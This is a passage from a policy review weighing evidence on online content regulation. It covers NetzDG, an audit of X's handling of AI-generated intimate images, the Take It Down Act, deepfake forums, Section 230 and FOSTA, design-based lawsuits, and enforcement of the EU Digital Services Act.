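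But these figures can hide over-removal. A company typically checked a reported post against its own rules first and considered German law only if the post passed. Removing a post under the company's rules also avoided legal consequences under NetzDG. If a moderator deleted a lawful post out of caution, the deletion would therefore look like ordinary enforcement of those rules. The German government's 2020 evaluation of the law lacked the data to assess the quality of removal decisions.

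In *Moderating Without Censuring*, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán argue that the law reduced hate without harming public debate. In the underlying study, they and Müller found no increase in complaints about censorship and no retreat from discussing controversial politics. This is some evidence against a broad chilling effect, but people whose lawful posts are removed may not tweet about censorship. They are more cautious in the study, where they note that a full assessment would have to include any loss of free speech. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) accept that removals may distort debate and suggest using language models to soften hateful posts instead.

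Civil-society groups that work with the targets of hate told Griffin, for *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech*, that they saw little effect from NetzDG on how common hate was. HateAid, a German organization, tested large platforms under the Digital Services Act between April 2024 and July 2025 and found in *Rights without reach* that much reported content stayed up. Both can be true even if NetzDG worked as measured, because an organization that deals with the worst cases every day may well not notice an 11% drop.

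### Two ways to report the same picture

The effect of legal force is easier to isolate when the same company handles the same material under two sets of rules. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test on X, formerly Twitter. The researchers used AI to generate nude pictures of five women who did not exist, and checked with face-recognition and image-search tools that the pictures resembled no real person. Ten new accounts posted each picture once, making 50 posts in total. The researchers, posing as the women, reported half of the posts as copyright infringement and half under X's own ban on non-consensual nudity.

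X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts behind them. Over three weeks, it removed none of the 25 posts in the nudity group and did not contact the accounts that posted them.

Chance cannot explain a result of 25 to 0. The obvious explanation is that X risked damages if it ignored a copyright notice, whereas no federal law at the time required it to remove an intimate image. Qiwei Li, the study's lead author, draws that conclusion ("Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't") in Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (2026).

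Part of the gap may come from how easy each type of complaint was to process. A copyright complaint needed a link to the original, a street address and a legal statement, and X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a shorter version. X allows consensual adult content, so a moderator with a nudity report had to judge consent from a picture and a short message.

The sample also lacked variety. X removed all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another, so it probably made about five decisions rather than 25. All five pictures showed young white women, the accounts were new, and the average post had about eight views. X might have responded faster to a picture that was spreading, and other companies may handle nudity reports much better. The audit does show that one large platform could remove such images within about a day but did not do so when it had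 no legal duty to.

The successful half of the test also showed that fast removal helps false claimants as well as real victims. X took down 25 pictures at the request of five invented copyright owners, whose addresses the researchers had generated at random.

### The Take It Down Act

Congress has since created the missing duty. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The criminal ban applied immediately, but platforms had a year to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the platform requirements on May 19, 2026, according to an FTC statement (2026).

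A victim's request must identify the image, state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and give contact details. According to the National Law Review, the platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies. When Li and colleagues tested the copyright route on X before their main study, reporting one picture did not get a duplicate removed, even on the same account.

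A summary by the law firm Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. If each ignored report counts as one violation, ignoring the 25 nudity reports in the audit could now cost X about $1.3 million. In *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC also tells platforms to make it easy for people to track their requests, for example by giving each one a number.

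The week before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then wrote to 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones. The letters threatened legal action and civil penalties, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026). FTC staff wrote that they had reason to believe each site was a "covered platform" and had failed to comply. A removal duty does little, though, about a picture that a site makes and gives to one user without publishing it.

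In September the FTC was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and no fine or lawsuit against a platform under the act was publicly known. As with NetzDG in its first years, the penalty works mainly as a threat. That may be enough to make Meta or Microsoft comply, but a nudify site with anonymous owners has less to lose.

There is also little evidence of misuse so far, but the act is easy to misuse because it lacks even the weak safeguards of the DMCA. A person requesting removal does not have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury, and the uploader cannot file a counter-notice. Requests about intimate images are also too private for a public archive like Lumen, so mistakes will be harder to find. Li warns in Hindi's article that a law requiring fast removal may lead platforms to remove other material as well.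 Li adds that victims still have to find the images, report them, check that they are gone and start again when they appear on another site.

### After MrDeepfakes closed

The website MrDeepfakes was one of the largest collections of sexual deepfakes, AI-made images or videos that put a real person into a sexual scene. The site was a product of displacement, since it opened a week after Reddit banned its own deepfakes forum. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the vote was the reason.

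In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined what happened next on three other forums. They name only 4chan, to avoid sending visitors to the other two. For each section devoted to deepfakes, they built a synthetic control by weighting other pornographic sections of the same site to match the deepfake section's activity before the vote. They used this control to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure.

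To test whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, where the events should have had no special effect. A gap counts as strong evidence if the deepfake section departs from its forecast more than any other section does, relative to how well each forecast fitted before the events.

| Forum section | What they counted | Average weekly gap from forecast | Rank among sections tested |
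|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

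Activity had no lasting, statistically clear fall on any of the forums, and it grew in several sections. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, 86% asked others to make sexual images of someone, often a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

The timing is less clear than it looks in the table. Activity on Website A began to exceed the forecast in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. An incident took 4chan offline from April 14 to 25, just before the vote. Only ten sections were compared there, so a section could rank first by chance one time in ten. Website B's "AI-generated" label covers any AI-made pornography, whether or not it shows a real person. The site's "Fakes" section grew about as forecast.

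Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret the growth mainly as displacement, but they did not track individual users from one site to another. The growth also looks too large to be explained by migration alone. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, and the increase on Website A was more than five times that. Better and cheaper image generators probably explain some of the increase. They would have raised activity in the deepfake sections but hardly at all in the ordinary pornography used to make the forecast. The study is good evidence that the vote and the closure did not suppress deepfakes, but weaker evidence that they moved deepfakes elsewhere.

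The data do not test the 48-hour rule because they end on September 30, 2025, more than seven months before platforms had to comply. Before that deadline, people posting the images faced a new criminal law, but the forums had no new duty to remove anything.

The rule will probably affect the three forums very differently. Website B already seems to comply with most removal requests and keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers that do not want their material there. 4chan accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days, often before anyone can act on a complaint. Website A offers no way to request removal, ignores copyright notices and appears to operate from Belize. NetzDG applied only to large companies that had a business in Germany to protect. The far right needed those companies to reach a wide public, but someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate needs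 only one forum like Website A.

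## What did broad immunity achieve, and what happened when it was narrowed?

Supporters of Section 230 say it let investors fund services that host strangers' posts without fearing ruinous lawsuits, and let those services moderate without becoming liable for whatever they missed. Critics say it also removed the services' reason to prevent harm. All three claims could be true, but the evidence for them is uneven, and little of it concerns Section 230 directly.

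### Investment in new services

Congress gave Section 230 immunity to every American service at once in 1996, before most of today's platforms existed. Researchers therefore have no American start-ups without it, and almost no earlier period, to use for comparison. Differences between the United States and Europe are hard to attribute to immunity, because American start-ups also had more venture capital and a larger single market. The best evidence comes from copyright, which Section 230 does not cover.

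In *Lost in the Clouds*, Lerner and Rafert (2015) studied the effects of a lawsuit about a video recorder. In 2006 the American cable company Cablevision announced a recorder whose hard disk was on the company's premises instead of in the customer's home. Film and television companies argued that Cablevision, not the customer, was copying and transmitting their programs. A trial court agreed, but in August 2008 a federal appeals court in New York reversed the decision. The ruling mattered to any start-up that stored customers' files on remote servers. Investors had reason to worry because record companies had sued the backers of the music-sharing service Napster, who settled for an estimated nine-figure total.

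Lerner and Rafert compared venture investment in American and European cloud computing companies before and after the ruling. French and German courts had meanwhile ruled against technology companies in similar disputes. The researchers estimate that the American, French and German decisions together brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion in venture investment over two and a half years. Investment in France and Germany fell relative to the rest of the EU.

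Investment rose where courts favored the start-ups and fell where they did not, which makes the finding more credible. But the financial crisis worsened weeks after the American ruling and may have affected European funds differently. The method also exaggerates the gain if money only moved from Europe to the United States, because a dollar that goes to Boston instead of Berlin widens the gap by two dollars. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, says it commissioned the study. Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse also helped pay for it.

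The study makes it plausible that legal certainty attracts investment, but its results can't be used to estimate the effect of Section 230 on investment, because a start-up with thousands of files may have more to fear from copyright damages than from a libel suit. Lerner and Rafert acknowledge that the study also doesn't show whether society gained overall, since they did not measure what the ruling cost the creators of films and music.

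### FOSTA

Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018, creating the nearest thing to an experiment on the law itself. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) targeted sites such as Backpage, the dominant American marketplace for commercial sex. A Senate investigation had found that Backpage removed words such as "lolita" and "amber alert" from advertisements before publishing the ads. Section 230 had protected Backpage's owners from lawsuits by trafficking victims.

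FOSTA lifted that protection for certain federal civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. It also created a federal crime of running a site with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that the site contributes to trafficking.

Services reacted before anyone could enforce the law. Craigslist closed its American personals section on March 23, two days after the Senate passed the bill. Reddit shut several forums and cited the new law, according to the Daily Dot. The Erotic Review, where clients rated sex workers, blocked American visitors until December 2019. Sex workers also lost VerifyHim, a tool for checking new clients.

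The Justice Department seized Backpage on April 6, five days before President Trump signed FOSTA. The department did not need the new law, because Section 230 had never protected anyone from federal criminal charges. FOSTA's main weakness as an experiment is that the two events came so close together. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, concluded in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that nobody can attribute the later changes in the market to one event or the other.

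Prosecutors rarely charged the new crime that FOSTA created. GAO found at least 11 federal criminal cases against people who controlled such sites between 2014 and 2020, and only one included that charge. By March 2021, no court had ordered restitution under the new provision, and a judge had dismissed the only civil suit for damages under it. Justice Department officials said that the law was new and that older statutes, mainly those on racketeering and money laundering, worked well. GAO did not count suits under an earlier trafficking statute, which FOSTA had also made easier to bring against websites.

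FOSTA, like NetzDG in Germany, worked mainly as a threat. Craigslist responded by closing a whole section, including its ordinary dating advertisements. The moderation dilemma roughly predicts this response, since closing the section removes the risk of misjudging an advertisement, though it also shuts out lawful users.

Some other sites moderated more. *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, an unpublished draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, found that at least two escort sites tightened their rules against advertising minors within two months. Craigslist could stay in business without personals, but an escort site has no other business. Whether liability leads a company to close a service or screen it better probably depends on how much of the company's income comes from the risky material.

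### Where the advertisements went

In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022) measured what happened after Backpage and Craigslist personals shut down. Each closed everywhere at once, so no unaffected city could serve as a control. But some cities had relied on them far more than others, and any effect should have been largest in the cities that lost the most advertisements per resident.

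The method clearly detected displacement. By the seventh month, every 100 advertisements lost from the two sites had led to about 73 new ones on other sites in the same city. More than three quarters of the increase went to offshore sites, where American law is harder to enforce. At least two of the remaining sites moved their registration from the United States to Europe in 2018.

The researchers found no statistically significant effect on crime. The last column of the table gives a rough range of effects consistent with the data, calculated from the study's standard errors.

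| Outcome | Estimated effect of the closures | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sex-trafficking cases | −2.5% | −33% to +28% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Female homicides | −1.6% | −23% to +20% |
| Reported rapes | +2.0% | −4% to +8% |

Zeng and colleagues call these null results precisely estimated, but that seems too strong for trafficking, since the data are compatible with a fall of a third. Reported cases are also a poor measure of a crime that victims can rarely report. A comparison between cities would miss any effect that was equally large everywhere, for example if the law frightened traffickers across the country. Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, takes the study as further proof that the law failed. The safer conclusion is that the closures moved most of the advertising and had no benefit large enough to detect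 in these data.

By contrast, the unpublished draft mentioned above found a sign that FOSTA may have reduced the sale of minors. Its researchers, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, looked at prices instead of reported crimes. If FOSTA made it harder to sell minors, fewer should have been on offer, and the price for the youngest people on the market should have risen. On a site where clients post reviews, that price rose by 7% to 17% relative to prices for older age groups. However, the site does not let reviewers list anyone as under 18, so the researchers had to infer who might be a minor. The price might also have risen because young adults wanted more money for a riskier job. The draft is a reason to doubt that FOSTA achieved nothing, but it is not yet good evidence that the law protected children.

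The move offshore also made investigations harder. FBI officials told GAO that their ability to identify victims and traffickers had fallen significantly. Investigators knew Backpage well, and it generally answered legal requests for information, whereas a request to a foreign site can take months or years. A large company may therefore be more useful to the police than its successors, even if it is a worse offender. The new sites may also have screened advertisements less well. The head of childsafe.ai, a company that monitors this market, said the sites perhaps could not attract or afford the technical staff Backpage had employed.

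### Did the sites make sex work safer?

Opponents of FOSTA argued that online advertising protected sex workers by letting them check clients in advance and work indoors. *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2024) is their best-known evidence. It compares cities where Craigslist had opened its erotic services section with cities where it had not yet done so, and finds that the section probably reduced homicides of women by 12% to 18% and reported rapes by 7% to 9%.

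These effects are surprisingly large. The homicide figure covers all women, but only some murdered women are sex workers. If sex workers made up 5% of the victims, for example, ending all of those murders would reduce the total by only 5%. Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat (2019), in *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?*, made a similar objection to earlier drafts. They added that no reliable count of murdered sex workers exists, and that the researchers had not accounted for other causes of the decline in homicides. They did not check the statistics themselves.

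They also pointed out that the estimated fall in homicides had shrunk from 17.4% in the 2017 draft to 10% in 2019, and that the finding on rape had disappeared. The published article has both the larger homicide effect and the finding on rape. An estimate that varies this much depends heavily on choices in the analysis, so its size is doubtful, though its direction may well be right.

Even a sound estimate of Craigslist's effect would not show what FOSTA did. *Exploring “Craigslist’s Effect on Violence Against Women”* (2019) explains that the sites closed across the country at the same time, so researchers cannot repeat the comparison between early and late cities. The later study by Zeng, Smith and Danaher does not settle the dispute either, because its range for homicides includes most of the increase one would expect if Craigslist's benefit had vanished, and because much of the advertising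 had moved elsewhere.

Sex workers mostly reported that things got worse. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) surveyed 98 people online and 38 who worked on the street. Of the online group, 72.5% reported greater economic instability after April 2018 and 81% had trouble advertising. Many also found it harder to screen clients. The street workers, most of whom had no bank account, did not feel the same immediate effects. Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer* cites another survey, by the sex workers' rights group COYOTE RI, in which 11% of those who had never worked on the street began to do so after FOSTA, compared with 17% among trafficking survivors.

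Neither survey can give a national rate. Sex workers' rights groups ran both, and people with strong views on the law may have been more likely to answer. *Erased* also recruited about a quarter of its online respondents outside the United States. Still, respondents could report directly whether they had lost income, advertising or screening tools. The surveys are less convincing about violence, because showing a change would require a record of incidents before and after the law.

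### Voluntary moderation and the case for reasonable care

Large platforms moderate content even with broad immunity. Facebook and YouTube ban much hate speech that American law permits. They also scan uploads for known images of child sexual abuse, although federal law requires them only to report what they find. Advertisers and most users prefer a service without such material, so a mainstream platform has commercial reasons to remove it. Section 230 reduced the legal risk of doing so, but it doesn't fully explain the moderation, because the same companies also moderate in Europe, where their immunity is narrower.

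Commercial reasons to moderate are unreliable, though. X did not enforce its own nudity rules when researchers tested them. Craigslist closed its erotic services section years before FOSTA, while it was still immune, and the advertisements moved into its personals section. Backpage had no commercial reason to turn traffickers away, because it earned money from their advertisements. The critics are therefore right about companies that profit from harm, and partly right about those that find prevention expensive.

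The law professor Danielle Citron and the legal writer Benjamin Wittes proposed a remedy in 2017, under which a service would keep its immunity only if it took reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses. A court would judge the service's general practices, not its handling of one post. A social network that investigates complaints and closes abusers' accounts would keep its immunity even if it missed a libel, while a site that invites users to post naked pictures of their former partners would lose it. What counts as reasonable could vary with the size of the service, so a hobbyist's forum would not be expected to have moderators on duty overnight.

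The main objection to Citron's rule is that proving reasonableness is expensive. Suppose a restaurant sues a review site over a customer's claim that the kitchen has rats. Under Section 230, a judge can usually dismiss the case after reading the complaint, because the customer wrote the review. Under Citron's rule, the restaurant would allege that the site moderates carelessly. The site might then have to hand over internal records and let the restaurant's lawyers question its staff before a court could decide. Even if the site won, it would have spent far more than one review is worth, so it would probably delete the review the next time someone threatened to sue.

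This objection is strong for small services, and the copyright evidence on over-removal supports it. It is weaker for Meta, which can afford lawyers and already keeps records of its moderation. Lawmakers could reduce the cost by listing the required steps, as the DMCA does for notices, instead of requiring "reasonable" ones. Nobody has tested Citron's rule in practice, and FOSTA is a poor substitute for a test because it punished operators for what they intended, knew or disregarded and gave no credit for careful screening.

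### The shield in 2026

Plaintiffs have meanwhile found a way around Section 230 that needs no new law, which is to sue over the design of a service instead of the posts on it. They argue that social networks encourage compulsive use, fail to check ages and make parental controls easy to bypass. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman who blamed social media addiction for harm to her mental health, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. Other plaintiffs now use the same approach against chatbot makers.

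The sum is trivial for Meta, but Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reports more than 3,000 such suits in federal court, and the same award in each would total $9 billion. Meta has said that state attorneys general are demanding more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026).

In April the highest court of Massachusetts held that Section 230 does not bar the state's suit over Instagram. According to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026), the court reasoned that the alleged harm came from the platform's design, not from the content of the posts.

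Meta and TikTok tried to stop some of the federal suits before trial by appealing to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court dismissed their appeals on August 10, 2026, in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (FindLaw). It distinguished immunity from suit from a defense to liability. Immunity from suit is a right to avoid trial altogether, which a trial would destroy, so a defendant can appeal as soon as a judge refuses to recognize it. A defense to liability is a reason the defendant should win, and an appeals court can still enforce it after the trial. The court held that Section 230 is only a defense to liability, because Congress did not explicitly promise freedom from trial. Another federal appeals court had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

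The digital-rights group EFF objects to the ruling, citing the full Ninth Circuit's 2008 statement that the law must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) describes the ruling as the latest step in several years of courts weakening the law. Both exaggerate a little, because a service can still ask the trial judge to dismiss the case at the start, and the review site in the example above would probably still succeed. If the judge refuses, the service no longer has a right to appeal until the case ends. It can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but when Meta did so over an earlier group of claims, the judge refused. A small company in that position may settle even if it would eventually have won.

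EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, notes in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit did not decide how far Section 230 covers design. The trial judge had rejected some claims because they concerned features that publish other people's material. The appeals court also restated its test, under which Section 230 bars a claim if the duty behind it would require the company to monitor third-party posts.

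The Ninth Circuit applied that test again on November 3, 2026, in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* The plaintiff argued that Meta had failed to ban sex traffickers from Instagram and that its algorithms had connected them with vulnerable people. The judges held that, eight years after FOSTA, Section 230 still barred her trafficking claim on both theories. They revived another part of her suit, which also alleged defective design and a failure to warn. The decision sets no precedent, but it fits the pattern of the other federal cases. A company may have to answer in court for how it built its app, but Section 230 still protects it from most claims that it should have monitored its users more closely.

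## What have systemic-risk duties achieved for platforms so far?

American plaintiffs challenge the design of social networks case by case in court, usually after someone has been harmed. The European Union instead gave the largest services a standing duty to look for dangers in their own design. This duty, part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), began to apply to the first of those services in August 2023, so there are now more than three years of experience with it. Most of the research is about what the companies report, and much less is about whether their services became safer.

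### The yearly cycle

The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides under Article 33 which services reach the top tier's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The duties apply four months after it designates a service. The Commission's press release *Digital Services Act* (2023) named the first 17 platforms and two search engines. By November 2026 its list had grown to 28 services, including Temu, Pornhub, WhatsApp and, since August, ChatGPT.

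Companies sometimes dispute how their users are counted. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, reports 74.5 million monthly users for its whole shop but 26.8 million for third-party content. The lower figure would put it well below the threshold. Zalando lost its challenge in the EU's General Court in September 2025 and has appealed, according to *Digital Services Act*, a running summary of the law by law professor Peers (2026). Amazon has also lost a challenge and appealed.

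A designated company goes through the same steps every year. Suppose a video app recommends videos of dangerous stunts to some teenagers. Under Article 34, the company has to identify the risk this creates and analyze how likely and how severe it is, including how its own algorithm contributes. Under Article 35, it has to reduce the risk, perhaps by no longer recommending such videos to minors. Under Article 37, an outside auditor paid by the company checks its compliance and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company later publishes the assessment and the audit report, except for confidential parts. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data, for example to find out how often 15-year-olds still see the stunts. The next assessment should build on what the company, the auditor and the researchers have learned.

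If the Commission suspects a violation, it can request information, open formal proceedings and issue preliminary findings, to which the company may reply. A final decision can carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The company can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments to change its practices, an arrangement Peers compares to a settlement. The Commission can hardly ever get a service banned, because the company must essentially refuse to remove illegal content and a court must be involved.

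These duties differ in kind from notice and action. The video app could remove every reported stunt and still violate Article 35 if its algorithm kept promoting new ones. Missing one video, however, would be weak evidence of a violation.

Reducing one risk can also increase another. Checking users' ages can help protect minors, but it can also reduce everyone's privacy. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EU's board of privacy regulators (EDPB), states that platforms should avoid age checks that unambiguously identify people online, and that the DSA's child-protection article alone does not justify storing a user's age permanently. There is no common unit for weighing a child's safety against everyone's privacy, so companies have considerable freedom in how they balance the two.

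### A public record of moderation

When a platform restricts a user's post or account, it must give the user an explanation, called a "statement of reasons". Platforms also send a copy, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission opened in September 2023. Anyone can download the database, whereas copyright researchers had only the notices that a few companies chose to share.

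*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof et al., 2024) analyzed 131 million statements that shops, app stores, social networks and other large platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping submitted 52% of them. Platforms cited their own terms of service in 99.8% of the statements and the law in 0.2%. The share of material that was illegal could be higher than 0.2%, because a platform can remove a fraudulent advertisement under its own rules without working out which country's law it breaks. Removals made out of legal caution may therefore look like ordinary enforcement of a platform's own rules, as under Germany's NetzDG.

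*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) compares all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms sent to the database in its first 100 days with the transparency reports that the same companies publish separately. A "remarkable fraction" of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. Drolsbach and Pröllochs, who examined the first 60 days, found that TikTok took nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026). That figure doesn't show whether TikTok had more bad content, applied stricter rules or counted differently.

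Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). Unless the companies used "fully automated" differently in each, either the reports or the database entries must be wrong.

To see whether reporting had improved since these early findings, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) compared the first 100 days with the 100 days to the end of October 2024 in *When Transparency Falls Short*. The average share per platform of one of the vaguest categories, "scope of platform service", which covers everything from nudity to language restrictions, went from 42.7% to 41.0%. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn left every optional field empty. X still reported no delay between the publication of a post and its decision,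 and said that 99% of its moderation was purely manual. Tessa and colleagues consider these entries implausible because most of what X reported was synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard to find by hand at that speed.

On a single day, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 records that dated the moderation of content before its publication. These were only about 0.1% of the day's total, but a simple automatic check would have caught them.

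Some of the fault also lies with the categories from which platforms have to choose. Ranucci and colleagues examined all 17. One is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and its official subcategories include nudity and forbidden goods, which overlap with more specific categories on the list. Every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a company can truthfully choose the vaguest label.

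They also had a language model sort the terms of 31 services into the categories, and this label made up 21.4% of its assignments. That result is weak because a human reader agreed with fewer than a third of the model's labels in a test sample. However, the overlap is visible in the Commission's own list without the model. Stricter enforcement of the present form would probably make entries more complete but not much more informative.

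The database is also of little use for measuring over-removal. The Commission keeps the moderated content out of it for privacy reasons, so researchers cannot check removals against the content, the way copyright researchers could compare a complaint with the page it targeted. The database doesn't show which removals an independent dispute body later overturned, either. Under the DSA, a user can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to such a body, outside the courts. Kaushal and colleagues found that the Commission's form had no field for these options, although Article 17 requires platforms to tell users about them.

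### Did platforms do what they promised for the 2024 elections?

The European Parliament elections of June 2024 were the first under the DSA. Tessa and colleagues used them to ask, as a regulator would, whether the platforms' behavior matched their risk assessments. In those assessments, the companies described dedicated teams, extra monitoring and new automated tools for the elections. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube listed the most measures. Pinterest and LinkedIn said their users did not come to them for politics.

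The researchers collected 1.58 billion statements of reasons from the eight largest social media platforms, covering March to October 2024. They tracked how many decisions each platform made per day and how long it took to act on a post. They separated lasting trends from regular fluctuations, searched for dates when the pattern shifted, and then read the stated reasons behind the most prominent spikes.

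Most platforms' activity grew slightly faster between the vote and the choice of the Commission's president in July, but the researchers found no meaningful change they could attribute to the elections. Of the eight most prominent spikes, they could connect only one to the elections. It was at LinkedIn, which had described itself as a minor risk. On September 11, three months after the vote, LinkedIn acted against an unusually large number of comments as election misinformation, about 45 days after people had posted them.

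This does not show that the other platforms broke their promises. Some useful measures, such as a link to official voting information, require no removal and do not appear in the database. Changes in election-related removals are also hard to detect in the total number of decisions. If one removal in a thousand concerns an election, doubling those removals raises the total by only 0.1%, which ordinary daily variation would hide. The researchers could identify that spike only because LinkedIn used the database's category for harm to civic discourse or elections.

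The study does show that an outsider could not use the database to check the companies' claims, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on companies to assess themselves. Tessa and colleagues recommend that regulators make more fields compulsory, reject implausible entries automatically, and ask a platform for an explanation when its data do not match its promises.

### What the risk assessments left out

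The Commission can see more than the public can, and in 2026 it began to say in detail what it thought was wrong with the assessments. Much of its criticism appears in Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Commission said Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce instead of examining its own marketplace, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. It called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary" because the assessment gave too little weight to outside evidence about how many children use these services. It also criticized the assessments by four pornography sites, which rely on visitors to declare their own age.

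In the first two cases, the company chose evidence that could not make it look bad. If a marketplace writes only that counterfeits are a known problem in online retail, neither it nor an auditor can tell a year later whether the problem has shrunk. A useful assessment would report, for example, that test buyers found 8 of 100 toys unsafe and predict that a new check on sellers would halve that number. The next year's assessment would then give the result.

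The most serious criticism so far concerns scam advertisements. On December 3, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of deceptive advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Many used AI-generated or manipulated pictures of public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. Meta had identified the risk, but according to the Commission, the risk "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual assessments.

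The Commission's account may be one-sided, since it is the accuser and Meta has yet to reply. But if it is right, Meta went through the cycle four times without much effect on a risk it knew about. The measures the Commission suggests are fairly ordinary: verify advertisers, let users report many suspected scams at once, train reviewers and exchange warnings with banks. Having to write down the risk was apparently not enough to make Meta adopt them. Meta earns its money from advertising, so its commercial reasons to moderate are likely to be weakest here.

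An annual audit may fail to catch a risk that never shrinks, because the audited company hires the auditor and the standard "reasonable, proportionate and effective" does not specify how many scam advertisements are too many. If each company also picks its own measures, an auditor's opinion on one marketplace is of little use for comparing it with another.

### The enforcement record

The Commission has fined three services a total of €870 million.

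| Service | Proceedings opened | Fine | What the Commission objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 18, 2023 | €120 million, December 5, 2025 | Lack of transparency, including in its advertising archive and researchers' access to data |
| Temu | October 31, 2024 | €200 million, May 28, 2026 | A risk assessment that did not examine its own service |
| AliExpress | March 14, 2024 | €550 million, July 20, 2026 | Failure to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products |

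The last fine is the largest under the DSA to date, as Stan (2026) reports in *AliExpress fine*. The fines have grown, and the later two were for failing to assess or reduce risk, which are the central duties of the system. X's fine concerned duties that are easier to check, because it is clear whether researchers can get the data.

Twelve of the 28 designated services have faced formal proceedings, according to the European Commission's list. None of Google's five services has, and neither has Amazon. The record alone does not show whether these companies comply better or the Commission started with the cases it thought it could win.

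Cases take a long time. The Commission fined Temu 19 months after opening proceedings, X after nearly two years and AliExpress after 28 months. After the fine, the company still has to change its practices. The Commission accepted X's plan for doing so in July 2026. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X will make its advertising archive easier to search, process researchers' applications faster, give them free access to public data and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect it automatically. It has six months to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. If X keeps to the schedule, the changes will be in place in early 2027, more than three years after the case began.

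The board of national regulators that advises the Commission judged X's proposed changes only partially adequate and its audit measures insufficient, and therefore considered the whole plan insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

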